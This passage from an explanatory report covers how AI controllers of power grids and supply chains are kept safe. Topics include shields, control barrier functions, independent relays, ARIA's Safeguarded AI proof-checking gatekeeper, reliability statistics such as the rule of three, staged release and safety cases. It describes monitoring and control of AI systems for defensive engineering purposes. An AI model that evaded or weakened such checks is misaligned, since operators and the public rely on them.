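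A shield has to check more than the immediate result of an action. The simulated warehouse robots described earlier need 2.25 metres to stop from full speed. If a robot is 3 metres from a wall, it can drive one more metre at full speed without hitting anything, but it will then be only 2 metres away, and no action can prevent the collision. The shield must therefore block any action that could lead to a state with no safe action left.

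Blocking a controller's actions can also interfere with its training. If the controller picks a high load and the shield substitutes a medium one, the training program may attribute the medium load's good result to the high load. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), a paper on learned controllers for devices that steer power between neighbouring feeders, warns that improvised blocking rules distort learning and lead to worse decisions. The controller also doesn't learn how to handle the limits in unfamiliar cases.

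*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) avoids part of this problem in a simulation of home batteries. A simulated battery stops charging when it is full, whatever the controller orders, so the limit holds without any learning. But training still counts an order to charge past full as a violation, which gives the controller a signal to stop giving such orders.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts a controller gradually as it approaches danger. Engineers first choose a function h(x) that is positive when the state x of the equipment is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the transformer, h can simply be the remaining margin, 100 − T, where T is the temperature. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available action satisfies:

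dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin changes under that action, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. For the transformer, the inequality becomes:

dT/dt ≤ α(100 − T)

With α at 0.1 per minute, the temperature is allowed to rise by up to 2°C a minute at 80°C, 0.5°C a minute at 95°C, and not at all at 100°C. The permitted rate shrinks with the margin, so the margin never reaches zero. If the margin starts at h(0), it is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) after t minutes. A transformer that starts at 80°C has a margin of 20°C, and at least 7.4°C of it remains after ten minutes.

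In operation, a small program takes the action u* that the advanced controller wants and finds the nearest action u that satisfies the inequality:

minimise (u − u*)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

Far from the limit, u usually equals u*, so the program does not interfere with the controller. Near the limit, the program reduces the load only as much as necessary.

The calculation depends on a model of how the transformer heats up. If the model underestimates the heating by 0.1°C a minute, a transformer that it predicts will level off at 100°C can creep up to 101°C. At least one available action must also satisfy the inequality. Suppose even the lowest load heats the transformer by 0.3°C a minute on a very hot day. At 98°C the inequality allows only 0.2°C a minute, so no action satisfies it, and the engineers have to add cooling or find a different function. Finding a function is easy for one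 transformer, but it may be the hardest part of the job for a whole grid, whose state includes thousands of voltages and flows that affect each other.

### Safety functions that share nothing with the controller

An independent safety function has its own sensors and computers, whereas a monitor or shield often shares them with the controller it guards. For the transformer, this function could be a relay with a separate thermometer that disconnects the transformer at 100°C, regardless of what the controller, monitor and backup are doing. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers this arrangement, in which safety functions that contain no AI protect equipment that AI controls.

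The benefit comes from multiplying small probabilities, which works only if the failures are independent. Suppose the controller and its monitor let the transformer overheat once every 10 years on average, and the relay fails on 1 in 100 of those occasions. The transformer is then damaged about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 1 in 20 of the overheatings starts with a power failure that also disables the relay. Damage then occurs about once in 170 years, even though the relay is just as reliable the rest of the time. Standards set lower permitted failure rates for safety functions that prevent worse accidents, but even a very reliable relay can't protect the transformer if it shares a power supply with the controller and that supply fails.

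A safety function can also cause problems elsewhere, as the relays at Spanish wind and solar farms did. Disconnecting a hot transformer, for example, shifts its load onto neighbouring transformers. Engineers therefore need to use STPA to analyse the safety function's own commands, including what happens if many relays act at once.

### Limits on speed and reach

A rate limit, which caps how fast a controller can change something, reduces the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. If a controller can change a power plant's output by at most 10 MW a minute, a wrong order to cut 300 MW takes half an hour to complete. An operator who stops it after five minutes has lost only 50 MW. The limit also slows the controller when a fast change is right. Small moves had a similar drawback in Tapia and colleagues' simulated electricity market.

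A reach limit caps how many sites one command can affect. If a controller can disconnect 5 MW at each of 200 substations, a single wrong command could cut off 1,000 MW. With a limit of ten substations, it could cut off only 50 MW. The limit has to cover all the controller's commands over a period such as an hour, or 20 commands in a row could still reach every substation. The controller must also be unable to change the limit. One way to enforce this is to give each region its own credentials, so that no single account can command them all.

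The same caution applies to software updates. A supermarket chain that installs a new ordering program in ten shops for a fortnight, then in a hundred, will usually find a serious mistake before it affects all thousand of its shops. Installing it in stages doesn't protect against a fault that appears only on an unusual day, such as the first heatwave after the program has reached every shop.

Limits on how far a controller's decisions can reach are unsuitable for some emergency actions. Automatic load shedding, for example, has to work in hundreds of places within seconds, so its relays act without a central command.

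### The gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI

The transformer's safe temperature can be calculated in one line of arithmetic, but nobody could work out a similar bound by hand for a neural network that runs a national grid. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, started a programme to find out whether AI could calculate such bounds. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the programme's budget as £59 million over four years.

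Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, argues that testing an AI system can reveal a problem but can't give much confidence that there isn't one. Testers try a finite list of cases, and the system will meet others. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions, with an upper limit on the probability of serious harm. The plan was for a "gatekeeper" to let an AI system act only if it came with such a guarantee. This required several parts:

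- A world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, such as how power flows through a grid. AI helps experts to write it, and teams of people audit it.
- A safety specification defines acceptable behaviour in terms of the world model. It might require that the chance of blacking out more than 10,000 homes in a year stays below 1 in 1,000.
- A proof certificate is a mathematical argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model. An AI system searches for it.
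- A verifier checks the certificate. It is a small program, and people have already proved that the verifier itself works correctly.

Like a good grid topology, a proof can be much harder to find than to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anybody can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. People don't need to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check. For the transformer, the world model would be the heating equation, the specification would be the 100°C limit, and the certificate could be a control barrier function.

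Dalrymple listed grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks among the possible demonstrations. The aim was to show that an AI system with a guarantee could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow area. Full deployment in that area would have to be worth billions of pounds. Another aim of the applications part of the programme was for at least one organisation to use such a system in its real operations. ARIA (2024) planned to fund this work with £5.4 million for ten teams, then £8.4 million about a year later. Separately, ARIA invited bids by 1 October 2025 for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning.

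### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, explains that ordinary AI systems had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He thought many of the skills the grant was meant to develop would soon be developed without it, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every bid. ARIA decided to put more effort into the tools for writing models and checking proofs, which any AI system could use.

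ARIA soon scaled back the plan to demonstrate the method in infrastructure. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency won't fund the second phase of work on physical applications. The first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and a few may get extensions. The programme now focuses mainly on cyber-security, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure.

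*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, confirms that the £18 million moved to the tools. It gives a political reason for the change as well as a technical one. Dalrymple had hoped that countries would agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, and Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its list of later applications still includes energy and supply chains. Some money for applications was unallocated in May, but ARIA hadn't decided whether to hold another funding round.

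ARIA dropped the next round of demonstrations before anybody had run the full test, so the change isn't evidence that the gatekeeper would fail on a power grid. But it makes the programme much less likely to produce the evidence a grid operator would want, which is a record of a guaranteed controller doing the job.

### Results from the grid and logistics teams

*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received first-phase funding for applications. One of them, SAGEflex, works on the electricity grid. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, which a central program would struggle to control. SAGEflex studies multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own controller that learns to work with the others. The university says companies haven't adopted this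 approach because it has no safety guarantees.

GradMAP, the method in Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn's paper, is one of the two main outputs listed on PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page. It trains 1,000 controllers, one for each simulated home on a standard test feeder. Each controller runs a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. In use, it uses only its own home's data and doesn't communicate with the others.

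The controllers still have to avoid overloading the shared network, which they learn to do in training. GradMAP includes the equations for how power flows through the feeder, so it can calculate how a small change at one home would affect the voltage at every other home. Most reinforcement learning instead treats the network as a black box that returns a score. GradMAP also adds a penalty for breaking a network limit and adjusts its size during training. The calculation is slow, so the method reuses each result for several updates, as long as the controllers' actions haven't changed much since.

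Zhou and colleagues report that training took less than 15 minutes on one workstation, three to five times faster than similar methods. On new test data, GradMAP had among the lowest costs and the fewest or smallest violations of the methods they compared. This is useful progress towards controllers that rarely break the rules, but it isn't the guarantee ARIA was looking for. The simulated equipment prevents batteries from charging beyond full, but keeping voltages within limits depends on how well the controllers have learned to do it. A grid operator would still need a shield or a safety function for the cases the controllers get wrong.

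The logistics team, SAILS, studied medicine supply chains. It is led by HASH, a start-up that sells software for this kind of work and so benefits from demand for it. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than a hundred interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. With the University of Oxford and others, the team turned common supply-chain processes into mathematical models. It also created artificial data for testing and identified possible pilots, including managing temperatures during transport and responding to disruptions.

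The stakes are much higher for medicine deliveries than for the soup orders discussed earlier. Some new treatments are made from a patient's own cells, so there is no spare stock if a delivery goes wrong. A shipment that gets too warm may have to be thrown away even if the medicine is undamaged. HASH argues that an AI system in this setting has to be safe by design rather than only on average.

The interviews also showed that planners keep much of their reasoning in their heads, including how they weigh risks and when they think they can bend a rule. This is a serious obstacle because a verifier can't check a plan against a rule that nobody has written down. The facility managers in the cooling trials had the same difficulty, and a medicine supply chain has many more people to ask. SAILS has done necessary groundwork, but it hasn't yet reported a supply chain that runs on a guaranteed controller.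 ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners to build and test one or more systems.

### A proof holds only for its model

The main objection to proof-based assurance is that a proof applies only to the world model, and the real world may behave differently. In the transformer example, suppose a neighbouring transformer fails and its load moves to this one. The temperature could then rise by 5°C between checks instead of the assumed 3°C, and the peak would be 102°C. A verifier would not catch the problem, because the calculation follows correctly from the model.

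Sharma and Pursiainen think this problem will persist however good the technology becomes. Infrastructure systems depend on each other, so a small failure can spread in ways nobody assumed, and some crises can be understood only afterwards. The specification can also be incomplete. Ink & Switch, a research lab, gives the example of a surge in demand for vaccines during a shortage of labour and refrigerated transport. A choice that makes sense for one factory may cause shortages several steps down the supply chain, and a proof that covered only the factory would not rule it out.

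Supporters of the method reply that every way of judging a controller relies on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. If a company tests a controller on 10,000 simulated days, the assumptions are hidden in the simulator. With a proof, people can concentrate on the world model and the specification, because the verifier checks the rest. Ammann accepts that trust then depends on these two parts, and wants tools to help people audit them by searching for hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

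A model can also include uncertainty. Engineers who aren't sure whether the temperature can rise by 3°C or 5°C can prove safety for the whole range by switching to the backup above 93°C, though the backup will then run more often. This handles uncertain numbers well, but it doesn't help with causes missing from the model.

For those cases, Ammann proposes checking during operation whether the measurements still fit the model. If the temperature rises by 4°C between two checks when the model allows only 3°C, the backup should take over. When the rise starts at 80°C, the backup takes over at 84°C, with plenty of margin left. When it starts at 95°C, the backup takes over at 99°C, and the temperature may reach 101°C before the backup brings it down. This check therefore protects well against slow changes but less well against sudden ones, such as the voltage rise in Spain, which was too fast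 to give much warning.

The best practical evidence for proofs comes from software. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which attackers failed to defeat formally verified components during sustained tests on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But a computer program follows its written code almost exactly, whereas a grid contains ageing equipment, wrong settings and rooftop panels that nobody monitors. Ammann acknowledges that a complete proof for a neural network controlling a power grid may not be achievable, and hopes that AI can find simpler certificates.

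The reply is fairly convincing for something like a transformer, where the physics is well known and engineers can list most of the outside influences, but much weaker for a continental grid or an international supply chain. A company with a proof for its controller should still keep the separate relay with its own thermometer, since the relay works even if the model is wrong.

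## How much evidence is needed before the human steps back?

Even with a backup controller, limits and an independent relay, a company has to decide when the system can run with nobody approving its actions. The obvious evidence is a long run without failures, which can be enough for a controller whose mistakes do little damage. But if the worst mistakes have to be extremely rare, no test will be long enough to show that they are.

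### The rule of three

Suppose a controller runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If every hour carries the same small probability p of failure, and the hours are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

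p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. That is what "95% confidence" means here, not a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

The distillation controller at Yokkaichi ran for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours, without problems caused by the model. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one problem in 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months. By the same rule, if none of the 266 automatic feeder operations that the US Department of Energy examined had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous operations could still have been as high as 3/266, or 1.1%.

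| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as the usual limit for airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

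Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also examined a popular shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

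Slow decisions are a partial exception. Testers can run a program that decides once a day, such as one that picks tomorrow's generators, through years of simulated days in an afternoon. If each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's flight target would require about 1.3 years of testing to reveal one failure on average. They consider this optimistic, because slow programs usually take longer to run and each answer has to be checked.

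Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

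A clean record is also a weak guide to the future. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knows nothing else about a program, t₀ hours without a failure give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of another 1,000, and only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

### What can spoil the count

The rule of three assumes that the hours are independent. In the table, 1,000 units need only 30 hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, but if they all run the same program through the same mild weekend, they mostly repeat one test 1,000 times. Failures can also cluster, because whatever caused one may still be present a minute later. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with this by treating the chance of failure just after another failure as a separate unknown.

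Test conditions also have to match operating conditions. If storms make up 1% of the year, 30,000 representative hours include only 300 hours of storms. A clean record then shows only that the failure rate in storms is below 1 in 100 hours, which is weak evidence about the hours that matter most. Aurora's driverless trucks stayed off the road in bad weather, so their record provides even less evidence of how they would perform in it. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

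The third assumption is that the software stays the same, so strictly speaking every fix restarts the count.

Finally, someone has to notice failures and record what kind they were. A monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, and the second is usually far more dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the log doesn't record the kind of failure, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can end up too confident.

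### Starting with some prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify all of those probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend largely on the ones they made up.

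Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The engineers make one limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at or below our design goal". The method then finds the least favourable prior distribution that agrees with the statement, and uses that. After n hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at or below p is at least:

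θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Here ε is the design goal, which must be stricter than p, and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets that goal. In the least favourable case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than p, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart.

If p is 1 in 10,000 hours and the design goal is 1 in a million, reaching 95% confidence takes the following:

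| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the testing by three quarters, but engineers who doubt the system need more testing than the rule of three suggests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that high prior confidence could make the test mileage for driverless cars feasible. Testing remains impractical for the most extreme targets, even with high prior confidence. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, with a design goal 100 times stricter and 90% prior confidence, one unit would still need about 86,000 years of testing.

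With 90% prior confidence, a single failure during the test raises the required testing from 7,500 hours to about 123,000, if the engineers accept that the true failure rate could be as low as one in a billion. A nearly perfect controller would hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the controller being tested is not nearly perfect.

One source of the prior confidence is the company's record on similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n past projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence, but only if the new project really resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure that for software. Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source, a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

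Such a subsystem also reduces how much testing the rest needs. Suppose an accident may happen at most once in 10 million hours. Testing the whole system against that limit would take 30 million hours. If a separate relay stops all but 1 in 1,000 of the controller's dangerous failures, the controller can have up to one such failure in 10,000 hours. Testing then takes 30,000 hours for the controller and 3,000 tests of the relay, provided the controller and relay fail independently.

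### Rigs, simulators and fleets

In fault injection, engineers deliberately feed the system false readings, cut its communications or jam a switch, then watch what it does. A feeder may go a year without a fault, but a test rig can produce hundreds a day. These tests show how the system responds to each kind of fault injected. They give a failure rate only if the faults occur in realistic proportions, and engineers tend to inject the ones they have already thought of.

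A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control box to a computer that simulates the equipment around it. This can expose a slow message or a wiring mistake that a purely simulated test would miss. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on infrastructure built for testing, then on realistic systems that aren't in production, including hardware in the loop, and only then in production.

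A company also needs evidence that its simulator is accurate. Before each of 200 real switching operations, the company could have the simulator predict the voltages, then compare them with the measurements. If all 200 predictions are close enough, the rule of three puts the rate of bad predictions below 1.5% for operations like those. The result is weak evidence about heatwaves if none of the 200 took place in one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer was right.

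Fleets collect evidence much faster than single machines. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. These totals are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but those miles have to be free of deaths and driven with the same software throughout, on the same mix of roads that the human drivers in the comparison use.

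Less serious events provide useful evidence sooner. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles on US roads, so the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles without one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which found that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. This suggests that the cars may also have fewer fatal crashes, but doesn't prove it, because the two percentages show that the benefit depends on the type of crash.

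Combining all these sources of evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good development process followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### Releasing a system in stages

No test before release can establish that the system is safe to run without human oversight, so a cautious company gives it more freedom as the evidence grows. The table shows how an electricity distribution company might introduce software that reconnects customers after a fault on a feeder. The numbers are illustrative.

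| Stage | What the software does | When to move up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline replay | picks switches for recorded faults | no dangerous choice in 3,000 faults |
| Shadow mode | decides during live faults but doesn't act | no dangerous choice in 600 faults, and every answer within ten seconds |
| Advice | suggests switches, and an operator operates them | engineers can explain every suggestion that operators rejected |
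| Action with veto | acts after one minute unless an operator stops it | 600 operations, with no veto that prevented harm |
| Narrow limits | acts alone on 50 simple feeders, except in storms | 1,000 operations without a dangerous one |
| Wider limits | acts alone on every feeder that engineers have checked | – |

Yokogawa went through most of these steps at Yokkaichi. For the feeder software, 600 operations without a dangerous choice show only that such choices occur less than once in 200 operations. That would be far too weak a guarantee if the software were a repair crew's only protection, so the plan relies on a lock that holds the switch open while the crew is working.

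The company also needs rules for moving down to less autonomy, and should agree them before release, before anyone has a decision to defend. One dangerous command might send every feeder back to shadow mode until engineers find the cause. A failed sensor or an approaching storm might return one feeder to advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which control goes back to a system without AI. Moving down works only if there is still a fallback, so a company that has dismissed its operators or let their skills fade can't return to advice.

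Each expansion of unsupervised operation should be small compared with the system's record of running without failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system with 1,000 failure-free operations a 91% chance of completing the next 100 without failure, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that applies the same idea to driverless vehicles, basing the size of each stage on a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead.

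### The trap in shadow mode

Shadow mode tests a system on live data at almost no risk, but it doesn't show how the world responds to the system's actions.

A learned controller for a cooling system might run in shadow mode while the existing controller stays in charge. For every degree above the target, the learned controller orders enough cooling to lower the temperature by 2.2 degrees, because its training data understated the power of the chillers. The existing controller halves any error at each step, so when the room is 1°C too warm, the error goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The learned controller's orders shrink with the error and are in the right direction, so nothing looks wrong.

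Once the new controller takes over, a room that is 1°C too warm becomes 1.2°C too cold, then 1.44°C too warm, then 1.73°C too cold. After ten steps it is more than 6°C from its target. A year in shadow mode could easily fail to reveal this, because the existing controller would keep correcting the temperature.

People and companies respond too. A pricing program in shadow mode never discovers that competitors match its discounts.

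A related problem affects the stages in which an operator can veto actions. If the operator vetoes an action and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show the veto was necessary. Salako and Muhammad make this point about a monitor that brakes a car. Someone has to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the braking, using a model that may be wrong.

The remedy is to test the system in a setting that responds to its actions before it can affect anything important. A closed-loop simulation, in which each action changes the next measurement, would have exposed the faulty cooling controller within a few steps. After simulation, a controller can make small changes to real equipment, or run it on alternate days as in the trials at the university and the shopping building.

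### A safety case for a feeder switch

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It divides an overall safety claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. It also lists the assumptions, so people know what would make the argument fail.

The fragment below covers one hazard for the feeder software, which is that it makes a line live while a crew is repairing it.

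| Part | Statement | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim | the software is very unlikely to make a line live while a crew is working on it | claims A, B and C |
| Claim A | a lock physically prevents a switch from closing | tests on every type of switch |
| Claim B | crews fit the lock before they start work | 400 surprise visits, with no lock missing |
| Claim C | even without a lock, the software waits until the crew signs off | 3,000 realistic simulated repairs, with no early command |
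| Assumption | no other source makes the line live | crews test the line and connect it to earth |

If claim A holds, the software can endanger a crew only when the lock is missing and the software also acts too early. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident from the visits that the lock is missing in less than 0.75% of repairs, and 95% confident from the simulations that the software acts too early in less than 0.1%. It can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. Multiplying them gives at most 7.5 dangerous events per million repairs, or about one every 67 years for a company with 2,000 repairs a year. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the stakes.

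The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, but one error could cause both. A repair order with the wrong line number could lead the crew to lock the wrong switch and leave the software with no record that anyone is on the line. If that happens in 1 repair in 10,000, it will happen about once every five years at this company, and only the earth connection will protect the crew. The 400 visits and 3,000 simulations would probably not reveal such an error. Having each lock report its position directly to the software would help, because the software would no longer rely on the repair order alone.

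### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at driverless vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists hazards and weaknesses, and the safety case has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles. The developer has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show during operation whether a claim still holds. An indicator for claim B in the example could be the number of missing locks per 1,000 repairs. A rise to 20 per 1,000, or 2%, would invalidate the calculation even if nobody had been hurt.

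The University of York's AMLAS guidance (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) applies only to the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case.

Suppose the feeder software uses a neural network to predict whether a neighbouring feeder has room for more customers. The hazard is an overload, so one requirement might be that the network underestimates the load by more than 5% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The data would have to include hot evenings and days with a lot of solar power. Under AMLAS, the final verification uses data the developers didn't see during training, so they can't tune the network to pass.

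### What an update does to the evidence

A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that gaining confidence in a fix from operation requires running the new version for a long time. Retraining changes more than most fixes do, since it can alter a neural network's response to every input. The new version may also be worse than the old one, as Claude Opus 4.8 was on the vending test.

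Frequent retraining limits how safe a company can show a controller to be. If the company retrains it every month and runs it at ten sites, each version collects about 7,300 hours of operation. Even if a version never fails in that time, the company can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 2,400 hours. A controller that keeps learning while it works has no fixed version to test. The simplest solution is to freeze the controller, collect improvements, and release them together less often.

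Some of the earlier evidence still applies. In the feeder example, retraining the network doesn't affect the lock or the crews' habits, so claims A and B still hold and the company has to repeat only the work behind claim C. It can rerun all the recorded faults overnight, and it should examine every case where the old and new versions give different decisions.

Zhao and colleagues also show how to count part of the old version's record toward the new one if engineers can justify a belief about how the two compare. As a simple example, suppose they are 95% confident that the old version met its target and 90% confident that the new one is at least as good. They can then be at least 85% confident in the new version before testing it. The 90% is the weak point, because it needs its own evidence. A company whose AI agent runs on another firm's language model may struggle to provide any, because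 the supplier can change the model without explaining how.

### Paying somebody to disagree

Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Engineers doing a hazard analysis such as her STPA look for dangers instead.

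In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the most important dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The rule of three would have helped correct this assumption, since even a long record does not rule out rare disasters.

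One remedy is to have an independent team, which gains nothing from an early release, try to show that the claims are false. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad mention, makes this part of the safety case by recording "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be wrong, and requiring an answer to each. The repair order with the wrong line number is a defeater for the feeder's safety case. The team needs access to the raw data and the authority to delay the release, or it will be as powerless over the release as Zalando's pricing managers were over individual prices.

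An independent team that challenges a safety case won't find every flaw, because it may share the first team's assumptions. It still seems much better than leaving the challenge to the people who built the system. Dropping safety cases altogether wouldn't remove the bias, since a company would still believe in its product and would no longer have to write down why.

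## How should the tolerated risk change with the stakes?

The safety case for the feeder software limited dangerous events to 7.5 per million repairs. Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk a repair worker should have to bear. Engineers can calculate a failure rate, but deciding which rate to tolerate means judging what the benefits are worth and who runs the risk. British safety regulators have expressed that judgement in numbers.

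### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets the boundaries by one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
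- Below 1 in a million for either of them, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE wouldn't usually ask for more unless a reasonable precaution is available.
- In between, the risk is tolerable. People put up with it for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, because the public have the risk imposed on them. HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in mining, a worker's chance of dying was 1 in 14,564 in 1999/2000. HSE is now rewriting its guidance but said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

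The bands are the same whether a person's or a machine's mistake causes the death. HSE (2026) takes a similar view of AI, recording in the minutes of a January board meeting that employers' existing duty to manage risks covers it.

Suppose a worker does 100 repairs a year. If every dangerous event in the feeder example killed the crew, that worker's yearly risk of death from these events could be as high as 100 × 7.5 in a million, or about 1 in 1,300. This is only just inside the tolerable band, and the worker faces other dangers too. If the earth connection saves the crew 99 times out of 100, the risk falls to about 1 in 130,000. The software alone would therefore protect the crew poorly, but together with the earth connection it might be adequate.

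### As low as reasonably practicable

A company whose risks fall in the tolerable band must still keep reducing them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, allows an owner to leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

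Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed a ratio of cost to benefit at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but HSE says the ratio should be higher when the risk is higher. In a hypothetical example, 20 people work around a robot line, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with it. A sensor would halve that risk for 20 years, which prevents 0.01 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor's benefit is £20,000. A company that simply compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay £50,000 for it. But if an inspector considers a cost of up to three times the benefit proportionate, the limit is £60,000 and the company has to buy the sensor.

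If the line were ten times as dangerous, the sensor's benefit would rise to £200,000. The inspector might also raise the ratio to six, in which case the company would have to pay up to £1.2 million. A tenfold increase in risk would then raise the most the company can be made to spend by a factor of twenty.

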